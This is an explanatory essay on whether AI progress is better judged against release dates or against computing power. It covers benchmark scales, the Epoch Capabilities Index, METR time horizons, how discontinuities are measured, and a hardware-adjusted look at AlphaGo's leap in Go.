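# Judging AI progress by date or by computing power

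## How AI progress is measured and plotted

The public usually sees progress in artificial intelligence as a chart of each system's score against its release date. Researchers also plot the same scores against compute, the number of arithmetic operations behind a system, and the two charts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used dates to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, represented six to nearly nine months of ordinary progress in two months. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Anthropic might simply have done an unusually large training run, in which case the model's score might look normal on a chart against compute.

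### The vertical axis

Games have the tidiest measure. Under the Elo system, which began in chess, every player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. Leaving draws aside, the chance that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B stand for the two ratings. A lead of 100 points works out at a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points at 91%, or odds of ten to one. Those odds are the same for beginners and champions, and the scale has no top. The catch is that an Elo rating describes who beats whom, and someone who wants software written or a theorem proved has no opponent to beat.

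Language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT, are mostly scored on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems where the score is the percentage of correct answers. Scores can rise quickly, as they have on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and within months its Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of the set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that company's flagship model of September 2026, reports 98%. A chart of these scores can therefore show at most two more points of improvement, however much better Astra's successor is.

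The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round that ceiling. It merges many benchmarks into one score per model, by a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted a single equation to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models whose scores link the tests. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so a steady rise in the index with time or compute is not built into the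 method.

Epoch AI sets the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on this scale but 46% higher on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where the models scored 2.65 and 1.81, so neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is. In theory, a 10-point gain means the same from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the organisation updated in November 2026, shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual scores are less precise than a dot on a chart suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, and the width of that range equals about half a year of progress at the current pace.

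A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more coding would therefore put Claude higher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, while the outside estimates that Todd cites place it on trend on the general ECI.

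METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and then had AI models attempt each one about eight times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's own working time may be shorter or longer. METR estimates the horizon by fitting the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of the human's time in place of difficulty.

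OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Progress on this scale is naturally measured in doublings, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days on average between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% made horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single value, since a suite with too many easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together. The suite's longest task takes 30 hours, as Todd points out, so a horizon of 40 hours is beyond what it can measure.

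### How the scale can bend the line

Suppose a developer's models gain one unit of capability every year, and start three units below the difficulty of a benchmark with α equal to 1. By the equation above, their scores over seven years are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who saw only the first four scores would report that progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last four would report that it was slowing, even though capability grew at the same rate throughout.

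Time horizons can also mislead when they are plotted on an ordinary axis. Between GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes there are between eleven and twelve doublings. On an ordinary axis, the last doubling (from 55 to 110 minutes) takes up half the height of the chart, and the first six are almost invisible. METR therefore uses a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, as are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so a 100-fold rise is two. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

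Plots of the ECI and the time horizon are nearly the same chart with different vertical scales. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which by their formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line when plotted as capability scores and as a steep exponential curve when plotted as time horizons on a linear axis.

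Neither picture is obviously the right one. The even steps of the ECI depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shape, and the steps of the time horizon depend on how long people take to do the tasks. The order of the models is much more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, but the claim that a model was a leap depends on the size of a gap.

### The horizontal axis

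Dates are easy to use because anyone can look them up. METR uses the day on which a developer first publicly announced a model. But a date combines the effects of everything that changed since the last model, including bigger training runs, better methods, different data, and the developer's choice of when to publish. If a company waits two months to announce a finished model, the model's point on the plot moves two months to the right.

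Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The compute for a job is the speed of each chip, times the number of chips, times how long they run. Several compute axes are possible, depending on which job is counted.

Training compute is the computation used to train one model, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) where outsiders know about it. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵. On a linear axis with Gemini Ultra ten centimetres from zero, GPT-3 would be little more than half a millimetre from zero. On a logarithmic axis, GPT-4 is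 1.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and Gemini Ultra is 0.4 above GPT-4. A variant called effective compute also accounts for better algorithms.

Running compute, which many writers call inference compute, is the computation a finished model uses to answer a question or do a task. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a billionth of its training compute. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much. *GPT-6 Astra*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own index of model performance, lists Astra at 43 on the lowest effort setting and 57 on the highest, with the same training run and release date. The cost per task, a fair stand-in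 for running compute, rises from $1.42 to $6.24.

Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments, as distinct from the final training run. It is measured for a company over a period of time, not for a model, so it is easiest to estimate from a stock of chips. The largest data centre on Epoch's dashboard is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. It has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a third of that goes to useful work, the whole site could repeat GPT-4's training run in about half a day. A developer that gave a tenth of such a site to experiments for a year would use around 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of research compute.

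Training compute has the best-documented trend of these quantities. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which put overall growth at 4.2 times a year, attributed a yearly factor of about 1.7 to more chips, 1.5 to longer training and 1.4 to faster chips.

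Epoch's 2024 analysis projected training compute forward from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4's release, assuming growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The projection was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for the real model is 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weaker test of whether growth is steady than it looks, because the growth rate came partly from the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had a range of 3 to 7 times a year.

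Charts of AI progress by date and by training compute often look alike because compute has grown steadily. If every leading model used exactly five times the compute of its counterpart a year earlier, a chart by date and a chart by the logarithm of training compute would be identical except for their axis labels. The two charts place a model differently when its compute is well above or below what is normal for its date.

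### Where compute figures come from

Checking whether a model is such a case requires knowing its compute, which developers mostly do not disclose. Epoch publishes the main public collection of compute figures, but many of them are its own estimates, including those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It could not estimate the compute of many other notable models.

Data on training compute is scarcest for the models that attract the most interest. No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose parameters their developers keep private. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed even the size of GPT-6 Astra, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports no reliable compute estimates for recent models in general.

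The remaining option is to infer the compute, and the methods are rough. One starts from the developer's chips. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company used around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos Preview. Another method starts from the price. Todd took Mythos costing about five times more as a sign that the model is about five times larger. But a price also depends on profit margins and on how efficiently the chips run. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented models that were better and cheaper than their predecessors, and the price cut alone did not show whether they were also smaller.

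Extending the trend from GPT-4, at 4 to 5 times growth a year, gives an estimate of 1.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of April 2026, not far from Greenblatt's guess. But this estimate can't show whether a model had unusual amounts of compute, because it assumes that the model's compute followed the trend.

When compute grows fivefold each year, a threefold error in a model's compute is equivalent to misdating the model by about eight months, which is as large as the whole leap people saw in Mythos Preview.

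## What counts as an anomaly on each axis

A model can be called eight months early only relative to a trend line, which a researcher fits to the scores of earlier models and extends to the new one. The new model's residual is its actual score minus the score on the line, so a positive residual means that the model did better than the trend.

Earlier models don't sit exactly on the trend line, so a new model's residual should be compared with theirs. The model is on trend if its residual is no bigger than the usual scatter. The limit is commonly set at two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of cases if the scatter follows a bell curve.

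Dividing a model's residual by the slope of the line converts it to units of the horizontal axis. For example, a model 7 points above a line that rises 14 points a year is half a year early. On a chart against training compute, the same model might be 7 points above a line that rises 20 points per order of magnitude. It is then 0.35 orders of magnitude ahead, so it scores like a typical model with 2.2 times its compute.

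A discontinuity is a single advance much larger than the trend line predicted. How much larger is a matter of convention.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a sudden jump by how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once. AI Impacts is a non-profit that studied the history of technology to judge whether AI might advance in such jumps, which could shift power and take people by surprise.

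Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

The method subtracts the time that passed, so catching up after a delay doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives all at once, the discontinuity is zero. It is also zero if an AI company releases nothing for a year and then releases a model with a year's worth of progress.

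The old rate depends partly on judgement. For each new point, the researchers decided whether the trend so far was linear or exponential and how far back it went, then took the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. One jump did not change the rate they expected, but after two in a row they started a new, faster trend. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged it to be a clear departure from an established trend.

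AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. It found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and all 14 came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events, including the invention of the nuclear bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a discontinuity equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

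These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. About a third of its trends had a large, robust discontinuity. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* instead started from 50 technologies and counted 12 with "big" discontinuities. Its author guessed that a third of those would survive closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, though a commenter thought even this might be too high. Two of AI Impacts' 38 trends concerned AI, namely the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image recognition systems, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

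The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the curve used for the trend. The SS Great Eastern, an 1850s steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's biggest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed that steeper curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, a straight line through METR's time horizons from 2019 to 2025 rises by about 18 minutes a year, so the next doubling would count as more than five years early, even if it arrived right on METR's exponential trend.

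Stating the size of a jump in years assumes that progress is plotted against date, because the jump is compared with an earlier rate per year. Anything that grew steadily in the past, such as budgets or hardware, contributed to that rate, and a sudden increase in any of them can produce a discontinuity. According to Grace, the American programme that built the atomic bomb cost about $23 billion at 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. If progress in explosives were plotted against research spending, part of the 7,000-year jump would probably disappear. AI Impacts also compared explosives by cost and found no clear progress from nuclear weapons on that measure.

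For AI, the group did see a need to correct for computing power. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's request for someone to measure the recent jump in computer Go "adjusted for hardware".

The ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves this quickly, and a model could easily be important without coming close to it. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress on the ECI is 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

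### A simple model and three cases

A small model shows how the same advance can look different by date and by compute:

score = k × (log₁₀ of training compute + log₁₀ of algorithmic efficiency)

An algorithmic efficiency of 3 means that newer methods need a third of the compute for the same result. The constant k is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in either compute or algorithmic efficiency. Another constant would set the zero of the scale, but it cancels out when only changes matter. Ho and colleagues use essentially this equation for the capability scores behind the ECI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same form for the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

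As an illustration, suppose that in a usual year training compute grows 5-fold (0.70 orders of magnitude), algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold (0.48), and the best score rises 14 points. The compute and score figures match Epoch AI's current trends. The efficiency figure is a round number, and estimates of it differ widely. Together these figures imply that k is 14 / 1.18, or about 11.9. Compute then accounts for about 8.3 of the year's 14 points and algorithms for the other 5.7.

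Plotted by date, the scores rise 14 points a year. Raw compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the scores rise 20 points per order of magnitude when plotted against it. Suppose one year is unusual.

In case A, a developer uses 50 times as much compute as the year before, while algorithms improve at their usual rate. The score rises 26 points, exactly as the full equation predicts. That is 12 points above the date line, so the model reaches its score about 10 months early. But on the compute line, a 50-fold increase corresponds to a rise of 34 points, so the model is 8 points below that trend.

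In case B, compute stays flat and algorithms improve as usual. The score rises 5.7 points, which leaves it 8 points below the date line. The compute line predicts no rise when compute is flat, so the new model scores about 6 points above it.

In case C, compute grows 5-fold, as usual, but a breakthrough makes algorithms 30 times more efficient instead of 3. The score again rises 26 points. This time the model is 12 points above trend on both charts.

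| Case | Compute growth | Algorithmic gain | Rise in score | Against the date line | Against the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual year | 5× | 3× | 14 | on trend | on trend |
| A: much more compute | 50× | 3× | 26 | 12 above | 8 below |
| B: flat compute | none | 3× | 5.7 | 8 below | 6 above |
| C: algorithmic leap | 5× | 30× | 26 | 12 above | 12 above |

Cases A and C are identical on a chart by date, and only the chart against compute separates them. If c is the extra compute beyond the usual year's growth, and a is the extra algorithmic gain, both in orders of magnitude, the two residuals are:

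residual by date = k × (a + c)

residual by compute = k × (a − 0.68c)

The 0.68 is the usual algorithmic gain divided by the usual growth in compute. It appears because a line through raw compute also includes algorithmic progress. A tenfold increase in compute adds 11.9 points by itself, but the compute line rises 20 points for each tenfold increase. The other 8 points come from the better algorithms that normally arrive in the 17 months or so that compute takes to grow that much. In case A, compute grew by as much as it usually does in 2.4 years, but algorithms had only one year to improve. A model can therefore fall below the compute line even if nothing went wrong.

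The 2008 jump in computer chess ratings had two causes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows ratings from a Swedish association rising smoothly for decades, except in 2008, when they jumped four years ahead of trend. That year, a much stronger program called Rybka 3 took the lead, and the association moved some programs to a faster computer. Two other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a big jump, so software was part of the cause. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points that year, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the other two, which suggests that the faster computer explains the rest. The computer was used to play the games, so this was a change in running compute rather than training compute, but the same reasoning applies to both.

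### What the full equation can't tell

The full equation's exact match with case A is less impressive than it sounds, because the example states that algorithms became 3 times more efficient. With real models, nobody can look that number up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. If the efficiency figure comes from the model's own score, the equation will fit every case exactly, including case C. It makes a real prediction only if the figure comes from somewhere else, such as earlier models or a direct comparison of old and new training methods.

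The equation also assumes that compute and algorithms contribute separately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, alongside LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times more compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times more to reach a more demanding one, so the newer algorithm's advantage grew with compute. If algorithms generally work this way, the developer in case A would gain more than 26 points, because the extra compute would also make its methods more efficient. These experiments used tiny models, with 29 million parameters at most, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation.

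*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until algorithmic quality equals compute. Past that point, case B would bring no improvement.

Whitfill and colleagues have a different reason to doubt case B. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, so progress would eventually stop if a developer's total compute stopped growing. The 5.7 points in case B are therefore most believable for a developer that holds its training runs at the same size for a year but keeps expanding its experiments.

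### Why date and compute are hard to separate

When compute grows at a steady rate, charts of progress by date and by log compute have the same shape, so no amount of data from those years can show how much of the progress came from compute.

For example, the usual gain of 14 points a year could mean that k is 11.9 and algorithms improve threefold a year, that k is 20 and algorithms don't improve, or that k is 10 and algorithms improve fivefold a year. All three versions give the same line by date and the same line by compute. But if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept their pace, the score would rise 5.7 points a year in the first version, not rise in the second, and rise 7 points a year in the third.

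This doesn't harm a forecast as long as the steady growth continues. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in a 1995 textbook. By extending the line, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. They didn't need to know how much of the improvement came from faster machines.

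To separate the causes, researchers need models whose compute departs from the trend for their date. Some of these models are below the frontier. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected 231 models whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, so many models of a similar date had very different amounts. Their equation still depends on the date, because they assume that algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent effect of time in such estimates comes from growing compute.

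Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers also don't choose their compute at random. If a company saves its largest training runs for its most promising methods, the models with the most compute will also have the best algorithms. Analysts who can't observe the quality of the algorithms will misjudge how much the compute contributed.

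A cleaner approach is to compare models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Converted to the ECI's scale, their results give a k of about 9 points per order of magnitude, ranging from 7 to 11 across generations. That is around half the slope of 20 from dividing the ECI's yearly gain by the yearly growth in compute, which fits the idea that a line fitted to raw compute also includes gains from better algorithms. But twelve models from one company are limited evidence, and the largest of them are well short of today's frontier.

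Whitfill and colleagues ran a similar test on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the latter from the Chinese company Alibaba. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, across about four orders of magnitude. The slopes were similar, as the simple equation requires. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the developers had trained the largest models on too little data for their size.

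### A jump with an explanation is still a jump

In case A, the extra compute accounts for the whole 12-point residual on the date chart. But the model's users still have abilities today that they didn't expect for another 10 months. If those abilities are dangerous, there are 10 fewer months to prepare for them.

It also doesn't mean that outsiders could have predicted the 26 points. They would have needed to know about the 50-fold increase in compute before the model came out, and developers rarely publish such figures even afterwards.

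The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a good parallel. It took around 16 hours, about four times faster than the fastest ocean liner, and is one of AI Impacts' ten large, robust events. But aircraft had been improving for years. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds, if it could have flown that far. No aircraft counted towards the record until one could cover roughly 1,600 miles, and by then planes were much faster than ships. Someone could have predicted the jump by tracking the range of aircraft, but not by tracking only the speed of liners.

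### Too few points and too much choice

A residual is only as reliable as its trend line, and trend lines through frontier models are fitted to few points. Ho and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the growth of the best scores on their original scale, or about 11 to 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. An error in the slope alone could put a model 2 or 3 points above the line after a year, even if the model's own score were exact.

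Errors in compute matter even more. On a line with a slope of 20, a threefold error in a model's training compute moves the expected score by almost 10 points. If outsiders believed that the developer in case A had increased its compute 17-fold instead of 50-fold, they would place the model 1 or 2 points above the compute line, when it is really 8 points below.

Analysts usually draw the trend line through record-setting models. Every score contains some luck, and a lucky model is more likely to set a record, so the line tends to run slightly above the true frontier. People also decide which model to examine after they have seen the scores. If each of 20 models has a 5% chance of falling outside the normal range by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and that model will attract the headlines. In a fair test, analysts would name the model, the measure and the trend line before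 the score came out.

The start date of the trend can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI starts its trend of 14 points a year in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It finds a trend of only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 26-point rise in case A is 10 months early by the faster trend and more than three years early by the slower one, which it exceeds by 20 points.

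Even when a computer chooses the break in the trend, it can still find a speed-up that didn't happen. Ho and colleagues wrote a procedure that looks for the date at which progress sped up, and tested it on artificial data with no speed-up. It reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under the worst conditions. On the real scores, the procedure put a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times faster, just short of their threshold of a doubling. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to look for other evidence. Someone who picks the break by eye, after seeing where the line seems to bend, has no false-alarm rate to report.

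## AlphaGo, judged by date and by hardware

AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, produced the jump in computer Go that AI Impacts wanted someone to measure "adjusted for hardware". In October 2015, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. This looked like a huge leap over the Go programs of a year earlier. But AlphaGo also ran on much more hardware than those programs, and people have argued ever since about how much of the leap remains after adjusting for the difference.

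### Computer Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. After one move each, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together in strength. A weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board, and each stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

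Computers were bad at Go for a long time. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to the level of the best human in 2017. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the world's leading program in 1997 was given an eleven-stone head start against three Taiwanese trainees and still lost one of the games.

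Faster computers didn't always make Go programs stronger. According to computer-go.info, chess programs could use extra speed to look further ahead, but from about 2000 to 2006 Go programs had no good use for it. That changed in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many possible continuations of the game, partly at random, and favours the moves that tend to win. Playing out more continuations gives better estimates, so faster computers made Go programs stronger again. By 2013, a program called Crazy Stone could beat a top professional with a four-stone head start.

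AlphaGo combined this kind of search with two neural networks. The policy network identified promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others. The value network estimated who was winning, so the search didn't have to rely only on simulated games to evaluate positions. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by having it play against itself.

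*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo and described its win over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". This is a claim about what people expected, not about the trend. The day before the match with Lee Sedol began, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected to wait another ten years, but Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

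At least one person, Hiroshi Yamashita, had extended the trend line. In 2011 he predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was only a year too early. Progress then slowed for a while. Brundage thought an updated forecast might have given a later date, but he doubted it would have been ten years away.

### Correcting for hardware

Brundage began with the programs DeepMind had compared AlphaGo with, which were established ones such as Crazy Stone and Zen. The comparison did not include two newer programs that had recently become much better by adding neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan. Including them would have reduced AlphaGo's lead a little.

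He then compared the hardware and could find no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Crazy Stone used no GPUs, the chips that run neural networks quickly. AlphaGo's standard single-machine version had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Its largest version, spread over many machines, had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's playing strength changed with the amount of hardware it ran on, giving it two seconds of thinking time per move.

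| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Distributed (beat Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's strength could vary by almost 1,000 points depending on its hardware, which Brundage described as the difference between amateur and professional play. He thought that with one GPU it would be only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen.

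Brundage concluded that comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes up two states of the art. One is the best play a small team can get from a small computer. The other is the best play 15 to 20 people, including some of the world's top AI researchers, can get from a massive cluster. Nobody had seriously tried the second before, so there was no earlier record to compare it with.

This is a good point, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it seems. More than half of the gain from hardware comes from adding a second GPU. The next 278 GPUs, along with 40 times as many CPUs, add only 430 points. A single GPU was probably a bottleneck for the rest of the machine, so the one-GPU version is a poor guide to how well AlphaGo played on modest hardware.

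AlphaGo's games against other programs give a rough estimate of how much of its strength hardware explains. On a single machine with 8 GPUs, it won 494 of 495 games against them. It also won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone four free moves. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points. If four free moves are worth three and a half ranks, as computer-go.info counts them, the handicap and the win rate together put AlphaGo about 1,000 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

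The version that beat Fan Hui was another 250 points stronger, for a total lead of about 1,250. Hardware accounts for a fifth of that lead if the comparison starts from the 8-GPU machine, a third if it starts from 2 GPUs, and three-quarters if it starts from one. These figures are rough, partly because the programs had five seconds per move in the tournament and two in the hardware tests. Still, an ordinary workstation with two GPUs would have been about 850 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win more than 99% of games.

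Other results point to the software. Facebook's program ran on as many as 64 GPUs, though with only 8 CPUs, and was much weaker than AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues also tested the policy network without search, playing the first move the network produced. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

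It's also not clear what comparison would be fair. Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, which would at least show how much they could gain from more simulations. But Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on 280 GPUs, and the Go programs of 2003 couldn't have made much use of a bigger computer either. The ability to play better with more hardware is partly an achievement of the software, but a chart of performance against hardware doesn't show it until someone runs the program on a bigger machine.

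Brundage also extended the relationship between GPUs and rating in the hardware tests to about five minutes of thinking per move, and predicted a rating of around 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo beat Lee, and DeepMind later rated the version that played him at 3,739, about 600 points above the version that played Fan Hui. DeepMind said the two versions had used similar amounts of computing power. Most of the improvement came from five months of further development, as Brundage had expected.

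### Chess and Go against computing power

Chess is the usual example of steady progress. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. A program passed the highest human rating in 2006, about 49 years later. Progress was steady enough for the IBM team behind Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to work out how much hardware they needed. They estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points.

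In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tested this relationship in both games. They collected 31 results for chess programs going back to 1957 and 104 for Go programs since 1990, and plotted each program's strength against the logarithm of the computing power it used to play.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
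| Share of the variation in strength that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo points | 180 | 396 |
| Average gain per year, in Elo points | 38 | 84 |

The slopes are almost the same, but the Go programs are scattered much more widely around their line. By the usual threshold of two standard deviations, a Go program could be almost 800 points above the line and still count as normal. At the average gain of 84 points a year, that is more than nine years of progress. So even a very large advance can look ordinary on a chart like this because the line fits so badly.

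For chess, Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% of the variation to other causes, such as better algorithms. But their line through raw compute, like any such line, also includes gains from better software. They cite a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

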